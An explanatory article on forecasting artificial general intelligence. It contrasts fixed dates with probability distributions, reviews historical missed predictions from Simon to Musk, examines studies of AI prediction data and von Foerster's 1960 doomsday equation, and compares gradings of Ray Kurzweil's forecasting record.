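# AGI forecasts, fixed dates and missed predictions

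## What is the difference between setting a date and giving a distribution?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. Researchers have been predicting when it will arrive since the field began in the 1950s. Some link it to the singularity, a predicted point at which technological change, usually driven by machine intelligence, becomes too fast or too deep to foresee. The best-known date for the singularity is 2045, proposed by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. People who work on AI call any such forecast an "AI timeline". Some forecasters name a year, while others assign probabilities to all the years in which AGI might arrive, usually including some probability that it never does.

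### What the forecasts are about

A date and a distribution both need a defined event, and forecasters choose different ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines AGI as a system that matches or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), requires only AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI could meet Alexander's condition years before Kokotajlo's, so two people who name 2031 and 2035 may not disagree.

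The term AGI is vague but still useful. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can plan to rope together when they are inside it, even though they will struggle to say when they entered. By his account the mist has already begun, since a February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that existing systems should count as AGI, though he thinks this sets the bar a little low. His own forecast is for "transformative AI", by which he means roughly AI that could take over the world if its goals went wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

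A reader objected that people would argue for years over whether that threshold had been crossed. Ord replied that a more precise definition has problems too. If the event is AI being able to replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs, the date may depend on the last 1%, perhaps jobs that people keep for reasons of legal responsibility, which matter little to anyone preparing for the consequences. Both have a point, because an event that outsiders can check may not be the one people care about.

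### One forecast in numbers

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster settles on a definition and writes down the following. The figures are invented.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Chance that it has arrived by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 7% | 11% |
| 2029 | 9% | 20% |
| 2030 | 8% | 28% |
| 2031 | 7% | 35% |
| 2032 | 6% | 41% |
| 2033 | 5% | 46% |
| 2034 | 4% | 50% |
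| 2035 | 3% | 53% |
| 2036–2040 | 12% | 65% |
| 2041–2050 | 12% | 77% |
| 2051–2100 | 11% | 88% |
| After 2100 | 4% | 92% |
| Never | 8% | |

The middle column is the forecast distribution. The right-hand column is its running total, which forms the cumulative curve when graphed. The curve climbs fastest in 2029, the modal (single most likely) year. It flattens through the 2030s and levels off at 92%, because the forecaster gives an 8% chance that AGI never arrives. The median date is the end of 2034, where the curve crosses 50%. The long run of small probabilities on late dates is the tail.

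The modal year, 2029, comes five years before the median. The forecaster gives AGI only a 20% chance of arriving by the end of that year. Most forecasts of this kind are lopsided in the same way, because AGI cannot arrive before today but nothing limits how late it may arrive. Each early year is a little more likely than each late one, but there are so many late years that together they hold most of the probability.

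Real forecasts look much like this. Kokotajlo's distribution, as Ord describes it, peaks in 2028, with only a 27% chance that AGI arrives by then. Its median is 2030, and its middle 80% runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Alexander gives 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, and adds that his "modal scenario" has AGI in 2031, three years before his median. These figures do not quite fit together if "modal" means the single most likely year. He puts 25% on 2026 and 2027 together and another 25% on the seven years from 2028 to 2034, so 2031 could be the most likely year only if it held more than half of that second 25%. He probably means the scenario he finds most typical.

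A remark such as "I have a two-year timeline" could refer to several statistics. The LessWrong post *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline* points out that any probability on AGI never arriving makes the plain mean infinite or undefined. A forecaster can take the mean over only the futures in which AGI does arrive, but that figure depends heavily on the far tail. In the table, if the 4% that lies beyond 2100 falls on average in 2150, the mean is about 2044; if it falls on average in 2500, the mean is about 2059. The median is the same in both cases, but it moves a year earlier if the forecaster excludes "never", because half of the remaining 92% has accumulated by the end of 2033.

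Confusing these numbers can mislead readers about whether a forecast has changed. In early 2026 several newspapers reported that the date predicted in *AI 2027* had been put back. AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the articles had compared an old modal year with a new median or a new model's output, though it granted that it had not displayed the matching figures prominently. A journalist who heard "2029" from the forecaster in the table one month and "2034" the next could likewise report a five-year delay, even though the forecast had not changed.

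### What each statement commits its speaker to

"AGI will arrive in 2029" is a fixed-date claim. It puts 100% on one row of the table, where the forecaster above put 9%. The claim is clearly false if 2029 ends without AGI, and it is also false if AGI arrives in 2028. The forecaster gave an 80% chance that there would be no AGI by the end of 2029, so its absence alone would hardly count against her forecast.

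Forecasters have long used both forms, and sometimes the same person has used each. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI predictions back to their original texts, quotes the mathematician I. J. Good guessing in 1959 that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", provided that it came within a century, which he thought more likely than not. This is a simple distribution, with a central date of about 1979, a spread from roughly 1972 to 1989, and some probability left for much later or never. Three years later, Good guessed 1978, with no spread. A range alone is not a distribution. When the AI pioneer John McCarthy said in 1977 that the necessary work would take "five to 500 years", he did not say how likely the near end was compared with the far one.

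Sometimes a single sentence contains both a range of possible dates and something close to a fixed one. Ord quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote in early 2025 that AI amounting to a country of geniuses in a data centre would come "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030". The first part only says that arrival by then is possible, so it would not be proved wrong if those years passed without such AI. The second is very nearly a fixed deadline, and Amodei would have to count missing it as a serious mistake.

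"AGI is plausible by 2030" is a hedged claim, like Amodei's "possibly". Shah and colleagues are "highly uncertain" about when powerful AI will come, but they find it plausible that developers will build it by 2030. They therefore favour safety measures that a laboratory could put in place quickly and that fit the way it already trains its models, since there may be no time for anything slower. Their claim is that the chance of AGI by 2030 is too large to ignore. If AGI has not arrived by the end of that year, they will not have been proved wrong, but anyone who said that it *will* come in 2030 will have been.

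This safety makes the forecast less informative, because "plausible" might mean 5% or 40% and a listener cannot tell which. The forecaster in the table could call AGI plausible by 2030 based on her 28%, and so could someone who put the chance at 7%. If a forecaster gives a number, others can at least ask whether it was a good one.

Listeners tend to turn distributions back into dates. Ord remarks that academics may hope people will read a named year as a median, but most people take it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expects some of that in 2027, because so many outlets reported the AI 2027 scenario as a sharp prediction. He advises giving up the single number in planning as well as in conversation. He compares officials who pick whichever timeline suits them to a mayor who hears there is a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year and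 carries on as though it won't.

### Why people compare AGI forecasts with prophecy

Forecasts that one event will soon change everything have a precedent in religion. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, a commentary from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the discourse around AGI "downright eschatological", meaning that it resembles teaching about the end of the world. Earlier generations often believed that they lived at the decisive moment, and they were usually wrong. In the third century BC, the statesman Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to crush the feudal lords at once because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". The claim that the next decade or two will settle the future is of a kind that has a poor record.

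The philosopher William MacAskill used this record to argue against the "hinge of history" hypothesis, the idea that we live at the most influential time ever, where influence means how much good a person could do by spending resources directly now. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill 2019) first estimates how likely this is before considering any evidence. If civilisation lasts for *n* centuries, only one of them can be the most influential, so the chance that it is ours starts at 1 in *n*. Allowing for a small chance that civilisation survives for a trillion years, he expects it to last a million centuries. Even if only the first tenth of those centuries are candidates, the chance is 1 in 100,000.

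*Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) grants that if we were at the hinge, we would certainly see signs of it, but people at other times would have seen signs too. MacAskill mentions early Christianity, the Reformation, the start of the industrial revolution and the two world wars, and suggests, as a cautious figure, that one century in the past hundred would have looked decisive to those living in it. The signs are then 100 times more probable if we are at the hinge than if we are not. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, raises the probability that we are at the hinge from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. If ten centuries in the hundred had looked decisive, the factor would be 10 and the result 1 in 10,000. MacAskill likens the belief that we are at the hinge to dealing a shuffled pack in perfect order. The sensible reaction is to suspect the shuffle, or in this case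 one's own reasoning.

MacAskill's argument is about how important a century is, not when AGI will arrive. One can expect AGI in 2034 and still think some later century will be more influential. The argument challenges the further claim, which MacAskill associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that the arrival of superhuman AI would fix the values that govern the whole future. It also treats all apparent evidence of a decisive age alike, whether Li Si's exhortation or a measured trend in computing power. Most of the dispute is over whether such different kinds of evidence should be treated the same way.

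MacAskill has since changed his view, saying in a 2025 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he now took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. He thought people who reasoned from the details of a case had done better than those who expected broad trends to continue, and he cited the early spread of COVID-19, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI itself. In 2020 he had objected that the case for a decisive age rested on informal arguments without data, but by 2025 he could point to measured growth in computing power and to tests of how well AI does machine-learning research. He admitted that he had kept score only informally and wished he had done it properly. He also admitted that superforecasters, the most accurate general forecasters, mostly did not share his new view.

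Defenders of AI forecasting can also point out that the typical prophet named a day and was sure of it, while the forecaster in the table gives a probability for every period, plus 8% for being wrong about the whole thing, and anyone can hold her to those figures. That is a reason to treat her differently only if evidence can count against her distribution, as a missed date counts against a prophecy. A distribution wide enough to fit every outcome might reflect honest uncertainty, or it might be a prophecy that avoids naming a date. It also matters what forecasters do when the early years in their distributions pass without AGI, and whether they learn anything from it.

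## What happened to the dates set for human-level AI and the singularity?

People have set dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and the best-known ones have so far been too early. The table lists six of these dates, with the speakers' exact words where the wording matters.

| Who | Year made | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1960 | By about 1980, machines able to do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Missed |
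| Marvin Minsky, as quoted in *Life* | 1970 | "In from three to eight years", a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" | 1973–1978 | Missed, though Minsky denied saying it |
| I. J. Good | 1970 | An "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years | 1984–2004 | Missed |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years" | 2023, with an outer limit of 2030 | Open until the end of 2030 |
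| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 1996 | The singularity in 2021 | 2021 | Missed, and Yudkowsky later disowned it |
| Elon Musk | 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | End of 2025 | Missed, and Musk named a later date |

### How optimistic were the early researchers?

Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. People often date this prediction to 1965, which would put his deadline at 1985. Muehlhauser traces it to 1960 and thinks that people who quote the sentence alone exaggerate what Simon meant. In the same passage, Simon wrote that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. Workers have a comparative advantage in the tasks where machines outdo them least, so people may keep doing a job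 even if a machine could do it better.

This softens Simon's forecast about employment but hardly excuses his forecast about machines. He distinguished what machines could do from what they could do profitably, and he put no limit on the former. No machine of 1980 or 1985 came close to what he forecast. In a 1957 talk, he had said more specifically that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

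The Minsky quotation is much less reliable. It comes from an article by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, denied the remark as soon as he saw it in print and later called it "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said that Darrach had described demonstrations that never took place. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". But Minsky did make an optimistic forecast in a 1967 book, where he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which would ordinarily mean by the 1990s.

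Good's forecasts put the ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, further away in 1970 than in 1959. In 1959 he guessed about 1979, some 20 years away, and he later guessed 1978. In 1965 he thought such a machine more likely than not before 2000. By 1970 he had moved to 1994, which was 24 years away.

Muehlhauser found that this optimism was limited to a few leading people from roughly 1956 to 1973, though people often attribute it to the whole field, then and ever since. Most early publications gave no forecast. At a 1961 panel, Minsky offered several bets on what computers would do, and John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait to collect. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in the early 1960s that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future".

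In the earliest survey, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. Nearly three-quarters therefore did not expect it by 1992, but the majority expected it by 2022 and were wrong.

After the early 1970s, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive soon. Muehlhauser believes the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. Of the published forecasts he examined, only three date from between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated the growth of computing power. AI researchers coined the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn their colleagues against promising too much again.

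Muehlhauser admits a gap in his evidence. Researchers who doubted that progress would be fast had less reason to publish a forecast than those who were excited, so those who published none may have been cautious, indifferent or privately optimistic. His findings still show that the founders' views are not a reliable sample of opinion in the field.

In their proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched the field of AI, the organisers expected ten people to make a significant advance in a single summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. They were wrong, but *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) concludes that their estimate would have seemed the most reliable of its day, because they were the best experts available, had broken hard problems into simple models before, and had a detailed plan. The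 philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who ridiculed AI research in 1965, proved much closer to the truth.

Muehlhauser is more hopeful. He guesses that he might well have been swept up in the optimism after less than 15 hours of reading, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. He acknowledges that he has the benefit of hindsight. Shannon's case gives his guess some support, because Shannon helped write the Dartmouth proposal and was cautious within a few years.

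### Vinge, Yudkowsky and Musk

Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, did more than anyone to popularise the word "singularity". In 1993 he predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. Boys Who Cried AI, a website of failed predictions, treats that forecast as closed in 2023. But the forecast is hard to grade, because the means might exist for some time before anyone used them. In the same essay, Vinge also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030. That is closer to a rough distribution than to a date, with most of the probability inside a 25-year window that is still open.

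Yudkowsky, who became one of the most influential writers on the dangers of AI, set his date of 2021 as a teenager. He reasoned that once AIs matched people, they would speed up the design of faster computers, and each generation would arrive sooner than the last. He later disowned his early writing on AI and now declines to name a year for AGI. He changed his mind long before 2021, so the missed date cannot have been the reason. But because he gives no year, nobody can check his present view on timing as they can his old one.

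Musk made his claim in April 2024, in an interview with Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Morris (2024) reported in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* that this brought forward his earlier forecast. In the same interview, according to HeraldLIVE's *AI will be smarter than smartest human next year, says Tesla's Musk* (2024), Musk defined AGI as AI smarter than the smartest human and expected it "probably next year, within two years". His best guess therefore expired in December 2025 and his outer limit in April 2026. At Davos in January 2026, he gave a new forecast, saying that AI smarter than any human might come by the end of that year, and no later than 2027.

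On a plain reading, Musk's claim was false. By the end of 2025, AI systems beat nearly everyone at some examinations but failed at work that ordinary employees do every day. Musk gave no test for "smarter", so a determined defender could still argue that he was right.

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) collects 44 missed claims by 30 people, six of them Musk's, and finds that all but two were too optimistic. Part of that imbalance comes from the method. A claim that something will happen by a certain year fails when the year ends, but someone who wrongly expected AGI in 2090 would not appear on the list for decades. The list also includes an explicitly probabilistic forecast by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. The compilers graded only its early tail, treating a probability distribution as a fixed date. Lists of failures like this one are hard to learn from,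 and anyone looking for a pattern needs predictions collected without regard to whether they failed.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

The best-known study of these predictions is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). It used a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had assembled for the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI. Wang and Potter searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI, including 95 about when human-level AI would arrive.

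The 95 predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong, working alone, reduced each to a single year. If a predictor gave a range, he used the midpoint, rounded down. He also used any year given a 50% chance, and the median answer from a group of experts. Some predictions covered only AI slightly below human level, or only superintelligence, and he left their dates unadjusted because the two kinds were about equally common. He had to judge whether a phrase like "during this century" meant a range or an end date.

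Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular beliefs about such predictions. One, which the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly named the "Maes-Garreau law" in 2007, is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. A later analysis of the same data, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a person's age and the number of years they expected AI to take. If people were timing AI to their own deaths, older predictors would have named much nearer dates.

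The other belief is that people always predict AI about twenty years ahead, near enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong during their career. The data supported this belief better. Of 62 predictions labelled expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 labelled non-expert (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, most of them made before the 1990s, showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else and that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones.

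Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public spreadsheet had no column for whether each predictor was an expert. They had apparently used a column recording *how* each prediction was made, and counted every entry marked "expert authority" as an expert's. Exactly 62 entries carried that label. As a result, Good, Kurzweil and the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec each appeared in both groups. Sotala accepted the correction but maintained in his own post, also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), that the wider conclusion survives, because experts still disagree enormously, many past predictions have failed, and psychologists find that people seldom develop expertise at tasks that give them no feedback.

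Armstrong reran the analysis with proper groups, and AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives median dates for the same groups.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

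People who had chosen to work on general intelligence expected it 18 years sooner than other AI researchers, and much sooner than outsiders. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse" but thought that every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead. These figures cannot show which group was right, because hardly any of the predicted dates have arrived.

The labelling error does not affect the total. More than a third of the predictors (34 of 95) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. That is a real cluster, though Armstrong and Sotala call it weak evidence of a preference for that range. The other dates were widely scattered. In their 2014 paper, Armstrong and colleagues reported a standard deviation of 26 years, even after leaving out dates beyond 2100.

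If AI is *always* twenty years away, predictors in different decades should name similar distances, which a cluster at one distance does not show by itself. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports a correlation of only 0.13 between the year of a prediction and the predicted number of years until AI, and predictions from before and after 2000 look much alike. So the expected date has slipped by about a year for every year that passed, at least over the period that the data cover well, although a constant distance need not be irrational. The early predictions break this pattern by putting AI closer than later ones did. All six from before 1980 were shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen less than 2% of the time if they came from the same distribution as the rest.

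The similarity between the graphs of failed and recent predictions is poor evidence that people were making the same errors. There were 15 failed predictions, and a prediction could count as failed in 2012 only if its date had already passed. This excluded, for example, any prediction made in 1995 that AI would come in 2045.

The method has other weaknesses. One person did the coding, with no second coder to check his judgement calls. The midpoint rule produces strange results for wide ranges. It would turn John McCarthy's 1977 estimate of "five to 500 years" into a firm date of 2229. A survey of 67 scientists is reduced to its median estimate and counts no more than one man's guess in an interview. The same person can also appear several times, as Good does.

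The sources were also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts in a later version of the collection came from three groups: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews by one blogger, Alexander Kruel, in 2011 and 2012. The institute that commissioned the search had grown out of that circle of futurists. AI Impacts found that people who volunteer a prediction in public name earlier dates than similar people who answer a survey. The cluster at about twenty years therefore probably reflects a habit of people who like to make predictions about AI. The 1972 survey suggests that the rest of the field was more cautious, at least then.

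### A doomsday derived from a curve

Most of these dates came from somebody's judgement, but in 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published one in *Science* that came from an equation. They were studying world population, not machines, but they found a singularity in the mathematical sense, a point where a quantity becomes infinite.

In ordinary exponential growth a population increases by the same percentage every year, so it doubles at regular intervals and never becomes infinite. Von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that people who can communicate also cooperate, so that a larger population copes better with its environment and grows *faster* in percentage terms. They wrote the growth of a population *N* over time *t* as

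d*N*/d*t* = *a*₀ *N*^(1 + 1/*k*)

where *a*₀ and *k* are constants to be found from the data. The solution is

*N* = *K* / (*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*

where *K* is another constant and *t*₀ is the date at which the bottom of the fraction reaches zero and the population becomes infinite. They called that date "doomsday". They fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained *K* = 1.79 × 10¹¹, *k* = 0.990 and *t*₀ = 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, a Friday. The typical gap between curve and data was only 7%.

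Since *k* is almost 1, the population on this curve roughly doubles each time the remaining time halves. In 1960, with 67 years left, it is 2.8 billion. In 1993, with 34 left, it is 5.5 billion, and in 2010, with 17 left, it is 10.9 billion. Each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into the remaining time.

The error bar on *t*₀ was 5.5 years either way, so the calculation pointed to some time between the middle of 2021 and the middle of 2032. Naming a day of the week was showmanship. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster did not really believe that the human race would breed itself to infinity, and he used the equation to draw attention to population growth. Von Foerster's article called for society to bring the birth rate down to about half its level at the time. Even so, he and his colleagues made a strong claim for their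 curve. They calculated that Charlemagne, using the population figures of his own day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, and that they could predict it to within about ten.

For a while, population kept up with the curve. Stuart Umpleby's list of follow-ups includes a 1987 article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the date. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that growth fell behind the curve from about 1993. The two accounts are compatible because the first concerns the size of the population and the second its rate of growth. In the early 1990s the world had slightly more people than the formula required, because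 population had grown faster than the curve in the 1960s. But by then the formula required growth of 2.9% a year, and the actual rate was about half that.

The gap opened quickly after that. The formula gives 6.9 billion people for the start of 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion, and 26.6 billion for the start of 2020, when there were about 7.8 billion. IBTimes UK reports that the birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. The formula had matched nearly two thousand years of data to within a few per cent, but it stopped working within about four decades of its publication because the behaviour behind the trend changed.

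Simon's forecast included no figure that anyone could check in 1970, so doubters had to wait for the deadline or dispute his reasoning. The doomsday equation implied a population for every year, so anyone could compare it with the census totals for 2000 and see that it had failed, a quarter of a century before its predicted date.

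## How accurate has Kurzweil been, and could his 2045 date fail?

Ray Kurzweil also took his dates from a curve, in his case one that tracks computing power, and he has stood by those dates for more than twenty years. He expects a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that people who exchange text messages with it will be unable to tell it from a human, and he expects the singularity in 2045. His claims are easier to check than most because a written bet covers the 2029 prediction and several people have graded his shorter-range predictions.

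### From computing power to two dates

Kurzweil bases his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that each generation of a technology provides better tools for building the next, so capability grows exponentially and the growth rate rises. He accepts that any technology runs into limits, but he expects a new one to take over each time, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. In a 2005 review of Kurzweil's work, reprinted in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), the economist John Quiggin identifies Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as the key to the argument.

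In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil used the law to predict dates by comparing computers with brains. He estimated that 10¹⁶ calculations per second would be enough to do what one human brain does, and that $1,000 would buy that much computing by about 2020. He expected the software to come from studying the brain. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he believed that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year and that the stock of scans and brain models was growing about as fast. He concluded that computers would have the hardware and software to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s.

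Kurzweil dated the singularity by comparing computers with all human brains combined. He estimated that ten billion people, at 10¹⁶ calculations per second each, have a total capacity of 10²⁶ calculations per second. He calculated that the computers built in a single year would match that total in the early 2030s, but he did not call this the singularity because it would not yet expand human intelligence very much. By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. He chose 2045 because, if the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, one year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

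The calculation depends heavily on the growth rate continuing to rise. To get from 10¹⁶ in 2020 to 10²⁶ in 2045, the computing that $1,000 buys must double every nine months. If it doubled once a year, it would reach only about 3 × 10²³ by 2045 and 10²⁶ in 2053. Kurzweil's starting point was also too high. A graphics card that cost about $700 in 2020 performed roughly 3 × 10¹³ simple operations per second, so $1,000 bought a few hundred times less computing than he had forecast. From that level, yearly doublings would reach 10²⁶ in about 2061. These counts are crude because they depend heavily on what one calls a calculation, but Kurzweil uses them in his own argument.

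Popular accounts sometimes misstate how Kurzweil arrived at his 2029 date. Orf (2026) writes in *Popular Mechanics* that Kurzweil predicted AGI for 2029 because machines would by then perform a trillion operations per second. But in 1999 Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by 2009, and he estimated that the brain was 20,000 times faster.

Kurzweil has not moved his dates of 2029 and 2045. His 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer* keeps both, according to Mediafax's Romanian profile *„Profetul” singularității*, and he repeated them in RIA Novosti's 2026 Russian article *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* ("Genius scientist predicted the exact date of the end of humanity"). His singularity was 40 years off in 2005 and is 19 years off in 2026, so Quiggin's joke that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always 20 years away does not fit him.

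### From 94% to 7%

Kurzweil rates his own predictions as highly accurate. In 2010 he reviewed 108 predictions about 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he found 89 "entirely correct" and another 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years, for a total of 94%. People usually quote 86%, a figure that Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, helped to spread. It covers 147 predictions, of which 115 were correct and 12 were "essentially correct", this time meaning a year or two late. Without the late ones, the score is 78%.

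For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to grade the same book's predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. In 2020 he did the same for its predictions about 2019, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. The programmer Dan Luu later graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that Diamandis had cited in support of the 86%. Luu read each prediction literally and judged four of the 59 correct.

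| Grader | Predictions graded | Right, at least in part | Wrong, at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil (2010) | 108 about 2009 | 94%, including late ones | 6% |
| Kurzweil, as relayed by Diamandis | 147 | 86%, including late ones | 14% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 about 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| A separate group of volunteers | The same 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 about 2019 | 24% | About two-thirds |
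| Luu | 59, for dates from 1985 to 2019 | 7% | 93% |

The volunteers could also answer "cannot decide", and did so for about a tenth of their grades. The totals differ partly because the predictions for 2019 were bolder than those for 2009, and Luu's list mixed the two with some older ones. But Kurzweil himself and Armstrong's volunteers graded predictions from the same book for the same year, and their scores are more than 50 points apart. Even the two groups of volunteers, grading identical statements, differed by 12 points.

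Luu also disputes how to read Armstrong's results for 2019. The volunteers answered "true" in 12% of their grades and "weakly true" in another 12%. When Luu averaged the grades for each statement, only three of the 105 came out as "true". Luu objects that volunteers could skip statements, so the pooled percentages might reflect who graded what. That matters for the 2009 exercise, where most volunteers graded only a fraction of the list, but much less for 2019, when 24 of the 34 graded everything and Armstrong found that leaving out the others changed nothing. Averaging is also biased against "true", because a statement needs nearly unanimous top marks to earn that rating. A fair summary of the 2019 results is that about a quarter of the grades were favourable and half were a flat "false".

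### Three predictions, several verdicts

Kurzweil predicted for 2009 that "intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel", and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted these as two predictions. One of his volunteers marked the first false and the second true, but complained that the second was trivial because almost all roads in 2009 were conventional. Another reader replied that the sentences made independent claims and deserved separate marks. Kurzweil scores 50% if the claims are counted separately and 0% if they are graded as a single prediction about intelligent roads.

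Splitting a prediction into parts can also lower his score. If the roads had needed sensors, standards and suitable cars, and he had predicted each of these, one mistake about roads would have become four errors. Kurzweil counted 108 predictions where Armstrong counted 172, so the total depends on who is grading.

How accurate Kurzweil appears depends heavily on how charitably his predictions are read. He predicted that by 2009 computer displays built into glasses would project images into people's eyes. He later defended this by noting that some such systems existed and that he had never called them common. Luu marked it wrong. Pilots were already wearing head-mounted displays in 1999, so on Kurzweil's reading the prediction was already true when he made it. A forecast that only requires someone to be using a technology gives readers very little information about when the technology will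 matter.

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people who spoke different languages would commonly use software to talk to each other by phone. He counted this as correct because smartphone apps for it had appeared at the end of that year. A reader who returned to Armstrong's results a decade later thought the prediction had come true only in the previous few years. Luu, writing in 2022, found that such software still worked badly for anything beyond helping a tourist. Depending on how well the software has to work, the prediction came true on time, came true about ten years late, or has not yet come true. Counting late predictions as correct leaves their dates untested, and the date is usually the most informative part of a technology forecast.

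Some disagreements over Kurzweil's record are about facts. He maintained that "many if not most" chips made in 2009 were three-dimensional, with layers of circuits stacked vertically. A 2008 market survey cited by IEEE Spectrum projected that such chips would reach only about 25% of the memory market, and 6% of the rest, by 2015.

Luu's strict grading also has drawbacks. He requires every item in a list to come true, so he marked a prediction of computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books as wrong because only book-sized ones existed. This lowers the scores of detailed forecasts, which are more useful than vague ones, so his 7% probably understates how much Kurzweil foresaw. But no independent grader has put Kurzweil above 50%, and only Kurzweil's own counts come near 86%.

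### Better than his rivals, or merely early?

Armstrong was impressed all the same. In 2013 he called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 turned out much less accurate, but Armstrong still suspected that most people's predictions from 1999 would have been a lot worse. Kurzweil also had some clear successes. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000, and Deep Blue did so in 1997.

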